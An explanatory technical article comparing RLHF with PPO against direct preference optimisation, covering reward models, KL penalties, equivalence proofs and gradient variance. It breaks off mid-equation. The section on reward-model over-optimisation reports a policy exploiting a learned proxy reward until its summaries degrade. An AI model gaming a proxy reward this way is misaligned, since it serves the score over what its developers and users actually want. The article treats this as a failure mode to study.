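# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus direct preference learning: is reinforcement learning inherently inefficient at optimising a reward?

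## Two ways to train a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what people pick. The method suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a good summary or a polite refusal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with making ChatGPT's success possible.

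Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a simpler alternative that uses the same human choices without reinforcement learning. In the experiments that introduced it, DPO gained more reward than the older method while changing the model less. In several later comparisons, reinforcement learning did better. Whether reinforcement learning is inherently inefficient, or whether the early experiments put it at a disadvantage, depends on details of both methods that are easy to confuse.

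### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy.

Before training a language model on preferences, developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses for it to imitate. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the log-probability of each demonstrated response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, identified two problems with imitation. The loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it trains the model to imitate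 every demonstration, including the bad ones. The fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference model, meaning that preference training starts from it and penalises departures from it.

Researchers next collect preference pairs. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests acknowledging the delay and offering a reasonable explanation, while the rejected one begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." Researchers collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten partly because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found with their labellers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Comparisons are noisy too. Stiennon and colleagues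 gathered 64,832 of them for their summarisation project, in which labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

To turn noisy choices into a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

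$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

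The assumption is convenient but sometimes false. Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst as C, A, B, then B, C, A, then A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Zeng and colleagues use a similar example to point out that no single reward function can reproduce such a cycle. The problem affects RLHF and DPO equally, since both normally assume the Bradley–Terry model.

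The reward model is a network that learns $r$ from the pairs. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response. They train it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over the data. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to go through the data only once, because a reward model overfits easily.

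*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward, a learned stand-in that training pushes up, from the "gold" or true reward, which is what one actually wants. The two rise together up to a point. Beyond it, more proxy reward brings less true reward, which is called over-optimisation. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the summarisation project, gives an example. A 28-year-old had asked on Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A policy that had been optimised too hard against the reward model began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest was worse.

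### The objective and its leash

The main defence against this is to keep the policy close to the reference model. Both RLHF and DPO aim, in their standard forms, at the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy generates. At a divergence of one nat, the policy's responses are, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model; at ten nats the factor is about 22,000. The training objective subtracts $\beta$ from the average reward for each nat of divergence.

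Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model has seen examples and its scores are meaningful. The right coefficient for the penalty is hard to guess. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, with the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 with most reward models and 0.0325 with larger ones of 70 billion parameters, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise and can tolerate a weaker penalty. Anyone who compares RLHF with another method has to choose this coefficient, and a bad choice can make RLHF look worse than it is.

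### One step of PPO

The objective is hard to optimise directly because nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, and ordinary training needs derivatives that cannot be computed through the choice of discrete tokens. RLHF therefore works by trial and error. Early work most often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following cycle.

1. Sample. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024.
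2. Score. The reward model gives each complete response one number, and the procedure subtracts the drift penalty for that response, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Say that the reward model gives 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-ratio is 8. The net reward is 1.6.
3. Subtract a baseline. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect. If it predicted 1.1, the response did better than expected by 0.5. This surplus is the advantage, $A$.
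4. Update with clipping. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one batch can move the policy.

The core of step 4 is the policy gradient, which moves the model's parameters in proportion to $A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where the gradient is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. The baseline matters because rewards have no natural zero. If every response in a batch scored between 5 and 7, an update without a baseline would push all of their probabilities up, and only small differences between these large pushes would reflect which responses scored higher. These errors average out with enough samples, but a single batch is noisy. Some newer algorithms do without the value network. They sample several responses to the same prompt and use the average reward of the others as the baseline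 for each, a method Zeng and colleagues call leave-one-out.

Clipping works on the ratio $\rho$ between the probability under the policy as it is being updated and the probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once the probability of a good response has risen by 20% or that of a bad one has fallen by 20%. This clipping restrains how far each step moves the policy from the previous one, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. The separate KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model. Real implementations apply the formula token by token, with a value estimate at each token, even though the reward model scores only the complete response.

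Ziegler and colleagues trained on each batch of responses four times, then discarded it and sampled a new one. Their runs used two million responses, or roughly 2,000 rounds at the larger batch size.

### What the word "reinforcement learning" bundles together

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss, much as one would train a reward model. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

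Moving from PPO to DPO changes at least three things at once. It replaces a policy-gradient update with a classification loss. It also changes the training data, because PPO learns on-policy from responses the model has just generated, while standard DPO learns offline from a fixed dataset that an earlier or different model may have produced. Finally, it removes the separately trained reward model that PPO uses to score responses.

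These ingredients can be used separately. Online DPO samples fresh responses from the model as it trains, has a reward model or a judge (often another language model) rank them, and applies the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. Best-of-n does not train the policy. The reference model generates $n$ responses to each prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest reward.

| Method | Policy-gradient update | On-policy sampling during training | Separate reward model |
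|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | No | No |
| Online DPO | No | Yes | Yes, or a judge |
| Best-of-n | No | No training; samples when answering | Yes |

Developers training models on mathematics or code often keep the policy gradient and the fresh samples but replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. "On-policy" can also describe the human labels. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues sent samples from the current policy to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Most later work trains the reward model once and freezes it, so the policy learns from new responses while the scores rely on human judgements of older ones.

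In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert describes the popular debate as whether anyone needs "value functions, policy gradients, and all", and calls that question overly simplistic. The table shows why. If DPO beats PPO, its loss function might be better, or PPO might have relied on a flawed reward model, which DPO doesn't need. If PPO beats DPO, the gain might come entirely from fresh samples rather than the policy gradient, in which case online DPO should get the same gain.

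### Four things "efficient" can mean

Much of the early evidence concerns reward per nat of KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A good method gains as much reward as possible for a given amount of drift, and best-of-n does very well by this measure. Gao and colleagues use a simple formula for its KL divergence: $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9.

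KL divergence is also an odd measure for comparing methods. A policy can drift in ways that the reward model ignores, for instance by switching to British spelling, and each such change increases the divergence without affecting the score. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence works well for tracking one method over time but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Yet the finding that made DPO famous was a comparison of this kind. A policy with a higher divergence may be less natural, less diverse or harmlessly different, and the divergence alone is not enough to tell which.

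Whoever pays the labellers cares about the reward gained per human label. Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons on a simple task, continuing a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The policy trained on two million responses scored by the reward model, or 400 for each human comparison. The reward model can also score responses to prompts that no labeller ever saw. PPO makes use of such prompts, whereas DPO in its basic form learns only from the pairs that people labelled. Whether the reward model's extra scores add information or just spread its mistakes is an empirical question.

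The comparison looks quite different when measured by reward per sampled response. The same two million responses now count against efficiency, whereas DPO generates none during training. Best-of-n generates its responses when the model is in use. With $n = 128$, it needs 128 responses to every question, which is why Rafailov and colleagues called it computationally impractical despite its high performance.

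PPO also requires more computing resources than DPO. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, full PPO uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and the value function. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the reference model need not stay in memory if its probabilities are calculated in advance. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days. That is not obviously wasteful, since training a bigger model instead would have taken far more compute. In the same project, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations.

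A 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows how far these measures can diverge. The reward came from a known function, a classifier of positive sentiment. For moderate KL divergences, they could estimate the best reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO fell well short of that optimum and looked inefficient per nat. The gap largely closed with more training, which suggests that PPO's inefficiency was mostly in the number of samples it needed, not in the reward it could reach per nat.

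### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

Rafailov and colleagues made the case against reinforcement learning. They argued that DPO and PPO have the same objective. In their sentiment experiment, however, DPO got more reward at every level of drift, even when PPO had access to the true reward. If PPO has the same goal and information at least as good, the problem would seem to be how it optimises. As a possible cause, they pointed to the high variance that policy gradients can have and the difficulty of training the value function meant to reduce it. We can call this the optimiser explanation, since it attributes the inefficiency to the policy-gradient update itself.

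According to the setup explanation, the shortfall is due to the circumstances of the comparison: poor tuning, errors in the reward model, the choice of training data, or a measure of efficiency that favours one side. PPO has many more settings than DPO, and an experimenter who gets several of them slightly wrong will see a weak result that has little to do with policy gradients themselves.

The two views lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

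| Change to the experiment | If the optimiser explanation is right | If the setup explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the true reward in place of a learned one | PPO still lags, since the update is as noisy as before | The gap shrinks as far as reward-model error caused it; bad tuning can keep the rest open |
| Tune PPO better | PPO improves but stays behind | PPO catches up or moves ahead |
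| Keep the loss, change where the responses come from | Little changes, since the loss was what mattered | Results shift a good deal, probably in favour of fresh samples |
| Keep the sampling, change the update rule | Other updates clearly beat the policy gradient on the same samples | The update rules finish close together |

These tests are not equally good. Supplying the true reward removes only one possible cause of the gap, since a badly tuned PPO will do badly even with perfect scores. If tuning lets PPO catch up, the gap was not inherent, but a failure to catch up doesn't prove the opposite, because better settings may still exist. Experiments that vary only one ingredient are more informative, but they also take more work, which is probably why they came later.

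The setup explanation is hard to refute because it is really a family of explanations, so if one is ruled out, another can be proposed. To count as evidence for it, an experiment should show that changing a particular part of the setup closes the gap. The optimiser explanation is easier to refute. An "inherent" shortfall must persist despite good tuning, accurate rewards and long training, so a single well-run counterexample would refute the claim for reward per nat. The claim could still be true of reward per sampled response, where more samples are needed to offset the noise in each update.

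## Theory: when both methods reach the same optimum

The claim that RLHF and DPO share a goal rests on a short derivation. The KL-regularised objective has a closed-form solution, and DPO comes from rearranging it.

### The best policy in closed form

For a given reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

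The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why no policy does better, use this formula to rewrite the objective. For any policy $\pi$ and a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

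The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest at $\pi=\pi^*$. Every other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
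|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 2.793 | 1.000 |

Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of about 0.32 nats from the reference model. Response B becomes slightly less likely, even though its reward is above the reference model's average, because C gains so much probability.

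Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would put about 80% of the probability on C, raising the expected reward to 1.76 and the divergence to 0.92 nats. The optima for different values of $\beta$ trace out a frontier, which limits the expected reward at each divergence whatever the training method. In this example, no policy within 0.32 nats of the reference model can have an expected reward above 1.35, since it would score higher than $\pi^*$ on the objective. If an experiment with a known true reward finds that PPO gets less reward than DPO at the same divergence, then PPO has either stopped short of the frontier or converged to a policy that isn't on it.

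The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3, an open-weight language model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ different ten-token responses.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that comparisons make the normaliser unnecessary. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

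$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The difference between the first two logarithms is the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, the log-ratios for A, B and C are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, and 1.03 is $\log Z$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Substituting the remaining log-ratios into the ordinary reward-model loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

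$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward model's score.

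At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and each response in a pair has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. Each update then increases the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the other, weighted by the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong order.

With enough labels, this process converges to the correct gap between implicit rewards. People in the example prefer C to A 88% of the time. Once the implicit rewards of C and A differ by 2, each label favouring C gets a weight of 0.12 and each label favouring A gets 0.88. Labels favouring A make up only 12% of the total, so the two groups have equal and opposite effects on the gap. Disagreement among the labels therefore stops the gap from growing. If the dataset has only one label per pair, as is common, widening the gap always lowers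 the loss on that pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing rewards in this form doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can express. Any reward function differs from an implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. But the proof applies to a policy that can represent any probability distribution over responses, and a real network has far too few parameters for that.

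### Conditions for equivalence

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved a more general result. They treated RLHF and DPO as two routes from the same comparisons to a policy, one by way of a reward model and one direct. The two routes end at the same policy under three conditions:

- **Exact optimisation.** Each training stage reaches the true optimum of its objective.
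- **Matching classes.** The reward network can represent exactly the reward functions that the policy network can represent implicitly.
- **Realisability.** The policy that would fit the labels best, out of all conceivable policies, is one that the policy network can represent.

With matching classes, the reward model and DPO fit the same data with the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same reward function. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy under that reward, which is by construction the DPO policy. For simplicity, the proof by Swamy and colleagues assumes that each optimum is unique, but the argument also works for sets of optima.

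The theorem holds even when data is scarce or labels are wrong. Given a hundred badly labelled pairs, both methods would arrive at the same bad policy. This is a stronger claim than "both methods work with unlimited data", but it depends on the three conditions. The condition that the classes match is more plausible than it sounds, since the reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model.

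### Why fresh samples add no human judgements

Swamy and colleagues also gave a reason to expect RLHF to do no better than DPO. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. In RLHF, human judgement enters only through the preference pairs. Training a reward model on those pairs can lose information about that judgement but cannot add any. Using the model to score fresh responses cannot add any either, however many are sampled.

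Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses to the first token, but there are too many possible responses to do this in practice.

The argument assumes that all the scores come from the original labels. It doesn't apply when labellers judge new samples during training, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, or when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. In both cases each sample adds new information.

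The equivalence result also concerns how much information the data contains, rather than how hard it is to find the optimum. Swamy and colleagues compare redundant samples to extra digits in a Sudoku that already has a unique solution, which add no information but make the puzzle easier to solve. In their experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO on the same human labels, so some part of the idealised account fails in practice.

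### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how DPO can go wrong on responses that nobody compared. Their example has three responses. In the only comparison, a person preferred the first to the second. The reference model never produces the third.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
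| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exact RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ is the probability of the chosen response and $b$ that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including 90% to a response that is not in the data. RLHF cannot produce this policy if the reference policy gives that response zero probability, because $\pi^*$ multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor.

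Xu and colleagues' general theorem is that every policy RLHF can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach every policy that minimises that loss. They write "PPO" for RLHF, but their proof uses the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, not the PPO algorithm.

The example depends heavily on the reference model giving the unseen response zero probability. A language model's output layer normally gives every token some positive probability. Suppose the reference model gives the unseen response a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly. RLHF can then reach the same bad policy if the reward model overrates the unseen response. With $\beta=1$, the reward model would have to score it 8.4 points above the chosen response. With $\beta=0.05$, a value from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 0.42 points would be enough. The single comparison does not rule out such an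 error.

Xu and colleagues accept that reward models, like DPO, misjudge unseen responses. They trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where both DPO and the reward model overvalued some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept these responses unlikely, which they attribute to its explicit KL penalty.

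Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, expressed this weakness as a condition on coverage. Their coverage constant $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy under consideration can multiply the reference probability of any response. DPO needs a finite $C$ that holds for all policies, which they call global coverage. This is a severe demand because, if the policies include one that always gives the same rare response, $C$ must be at least one divided by that response's reference probability. There are $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses, so some have a reference probability of $10^{-51}$ or less.

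Song and colleagues proved that, without global coverage, a policy can fit the true reward closely on the reference model's own responses and still have an objective value of minus infinity. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, $\beta$ is 1, and DPO's log-ratios for both are too low by 0.05. Their probabilities then add up to about 0.951. The missing 4.9% goes to the response that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO loss doesn't penalise this error, because lowering both log-ratios equally leaves their difference unchanged. The cancellation that removed $Z(x)$ from the loss also removed any constraint on the total probability of the compared responses.

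RLHF calculates the KL penalty on responses from the current policy, so it penalises the policy for moving probability to responses outside the preference data. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF optimum is at most $2R'/\beta$ nats from the reference model. The data then needs to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model's scores were unlimited, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

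The guarantee for RLHF is looser than it may appear. With scores between −2 and 2 and $\beta=0.05$, it allows a KL divergence of 80 nats, and even policies with a modest divergence can make particular responses exponentially more likely than before. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) question whether DPO training would ever output the disastrous policy, since Song and colleagues proved only that it exists among the policies that fit the data well.

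One experiment suggests that the problem matters in practice. Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss but added a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44% to 50%. The samples had no labels or reward scores, so they could help only by keeping the policy close to the reference model. The win rate was still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty is unlikely to explain all of DPO's shortfall.

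### When the networks are too limited

Realisability can fail even with perfect coverage and unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out which method does worse in each case, still assuming exact optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
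|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the true optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the true optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and the two classes match | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either can win |

If a limited reward model can't distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones, RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong scores, even when the optimisation is exact. DPO avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the preference labels.

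The harm to DPO from a limited policy is less obvious. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a small example with three responses (best, middle and worst) that have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, respectively. Raising $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and no value of $\theta$ raises the probability of both relative to the worst.

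Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between middle and worst. DPO fits them by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the best response. With $\beta=10$, $\theta$ ends up near 0.1, and the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model sets $\theta$ to raise the average reward of what the policy generates, so $\theta$ ends up near −0.05 and the expected reward rises to about 1.02. If most comparisons had been between best and middle, DPO would also have ended up near −0.05. When the policy can't fit every preference, DPO prioritises the pairs that are common in the dataset.

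Every response in this example has a reference probability of one third, so global coverage holds, but DPO still fails. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, which also assumes that DPO's implicit rewards closely fit the true ones. No value of $\theta$ produces such a fit in this example.

Shi and colleagues found that fresh samples don't always make up for a limited policy in DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF. Their result for the row in which online DPO beats both other methods needs some care, because their version receives true human preferences for its fresh pairs, which provide more information than a frozen reward model can.

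They also use the table to explain the original DPO results. Rafailov and colleagues had trained a fairly weak reward model, which is when DPO should win. But a weak reward model can't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO had the true reward.

### Why the policy may be harder to learn

If limits on the policy and limits on the reward model were equally common, neither method would have an overall advantage in the table. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually harder to represent, because it has to account for all the possible continuations when choosing each token, while a reward model only has to judge a finished response.

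In one example, the first token of a response is either "P" or "Q", and the reference model chooses each half the time. It then finishes correctly 90% of the time after "P" but only 10% of the time after "Q". A correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. This reward rule is simple, but with $\beta=1$ the optimal policy must begin with "P" about 68% of the time, and that probability depends on how often the reference model succeeds after each opening. DPO has to learn these token-level probabilities from comparisons of whole responses, while RLHF learns the simple rule from the comparisons and works out the probabilities during reinforcement learning.

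As a result, DPO can need more human labels even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, a property called sparsity. From $n$ comparisons, a reward model that favours sparse solutions can reduce its error to roughly $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because adding the value of future tokens means the problem is no longer sparse.

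With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, the reward model's error is at most about 0.04 and DPO's is at least about 0.15, ignoring constant factors. But as data accumulate, DPO's bound, which scales with $d/n$, shrinks faster than the reward model's, which scales with $\sqrt{1/n}$. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, these two bounds no longer show that RLHF has the smaller error.

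The theorem also relies on a training method that explicitly searches for sparse solutions, unlike ordinary reward-model training. The gap disappears in a standard simplified model that treats the entire response as a single choice. Shi and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in a small test with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). With 1,000 to 9,000 training comparisons, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer. If real preferences are simple in this sense, DPO is less efficient per human label, even if it requires less computation.

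### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only under a further condition, that the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response and $\beta$ is large.

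The earlier example with responses A, B and C meets this description if $\beta$ rises to 4. The optimal probabilities become 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, so the policy still gives A most often even though people prefer C. Yang and colleagues call such outcomes a failure of DPO, since its loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. They acknowledge that RLHF produces the same outcome, but in that case describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

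The algebra gives no reason to treat the two methods differently here. At those probabilities, the implicit rewards of C and A still differ by exactly 2, which reproduces the human preference rate of 88% and minimises the DPO loss given enough labels. The derivation doesn't require the preferred response to be the more likely one. Yang and colleagues identify a problem for anyone who expects either method to reverse the reference model's ranking under a strong penalty. Their other concern is about optimisation rather than equivalence. They warn that DPO's updates weaken as the policy improves, which might stall training before it reaches the optimum.

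### End points and speed

In all of these proofs, "RLHF" means the policy that exactly maximises learned reward minus a KL penalty. The proofs don't model PPO's sampled batches, clipping or value network, so they apply equally to a policy-gradient method that reaches the optimum after a thousand samples and one that needs a trillion. Shi and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO can take different paths and converge at different rates even when they share a solution.

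Therefore, none of the equivalence theorems rules out the optimiser explanation. A partly trained policy falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the derivation doesn't show how many noisy updates would close that gap.

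## Theory: why learning from sampled rewards can be slow

A policy-gradient method can be slow because its gradient estimates are noisy, but more samples reduce the noise. It can also be slow because the exact gradient is close to zero while the policy is still far from optimal. More samples don't help with that, so vanishing gradients support the optimiser explanation more strongly than noise does.

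### The noise in a sampled gradient

For a prompt $x$, the policy samples $N$ responses and estimates the gradient of its expected reward as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x,y_i)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, and the reward includes any KL penalty. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, uses this estimate unchanged.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. This is because probabilities must add up to one, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and so does any constant multiple of it. But the baseline can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses with rewards of 5 and 7. Each response has a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities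 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Without a baseline, sampling the better response pushes its logit up by 3.5, and sampling the worse response pushes the better response's logit down by 2.5. The average push is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 3. With a baseline of 6, either sample pushes the better response's logit up by exactly 0.5.

*Back to Basics* (2024) found the leave-one-out baseline much more effective than a moving average of past rewards, because it reflects the current policy on the same prompt. However, it requires extra samples. According to Lambert, subtracting the whole group's average reward, including the reward of the response itself, gives the same advantages up to a constant factor.

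Baselines help much less when success is rare. Suppose the one correct response has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The exact gradient on the correct response's logit is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. A single-sample estimate of it is zero 999 times out of 1,000 and about 1 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.032, which is 32 times the exact gradient. Averaging about 1,000 samples reduces the standard deviation to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline lowers the variance by only 0.2%.

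About 1.6% of 16-sample batches contain a success. In the other 98.4%, all the rewards are equal, so every leave-one-out advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

### Gradients that vanish without any noise

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the rewards of the policy's responses barely vary. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $L$ tokens,

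$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

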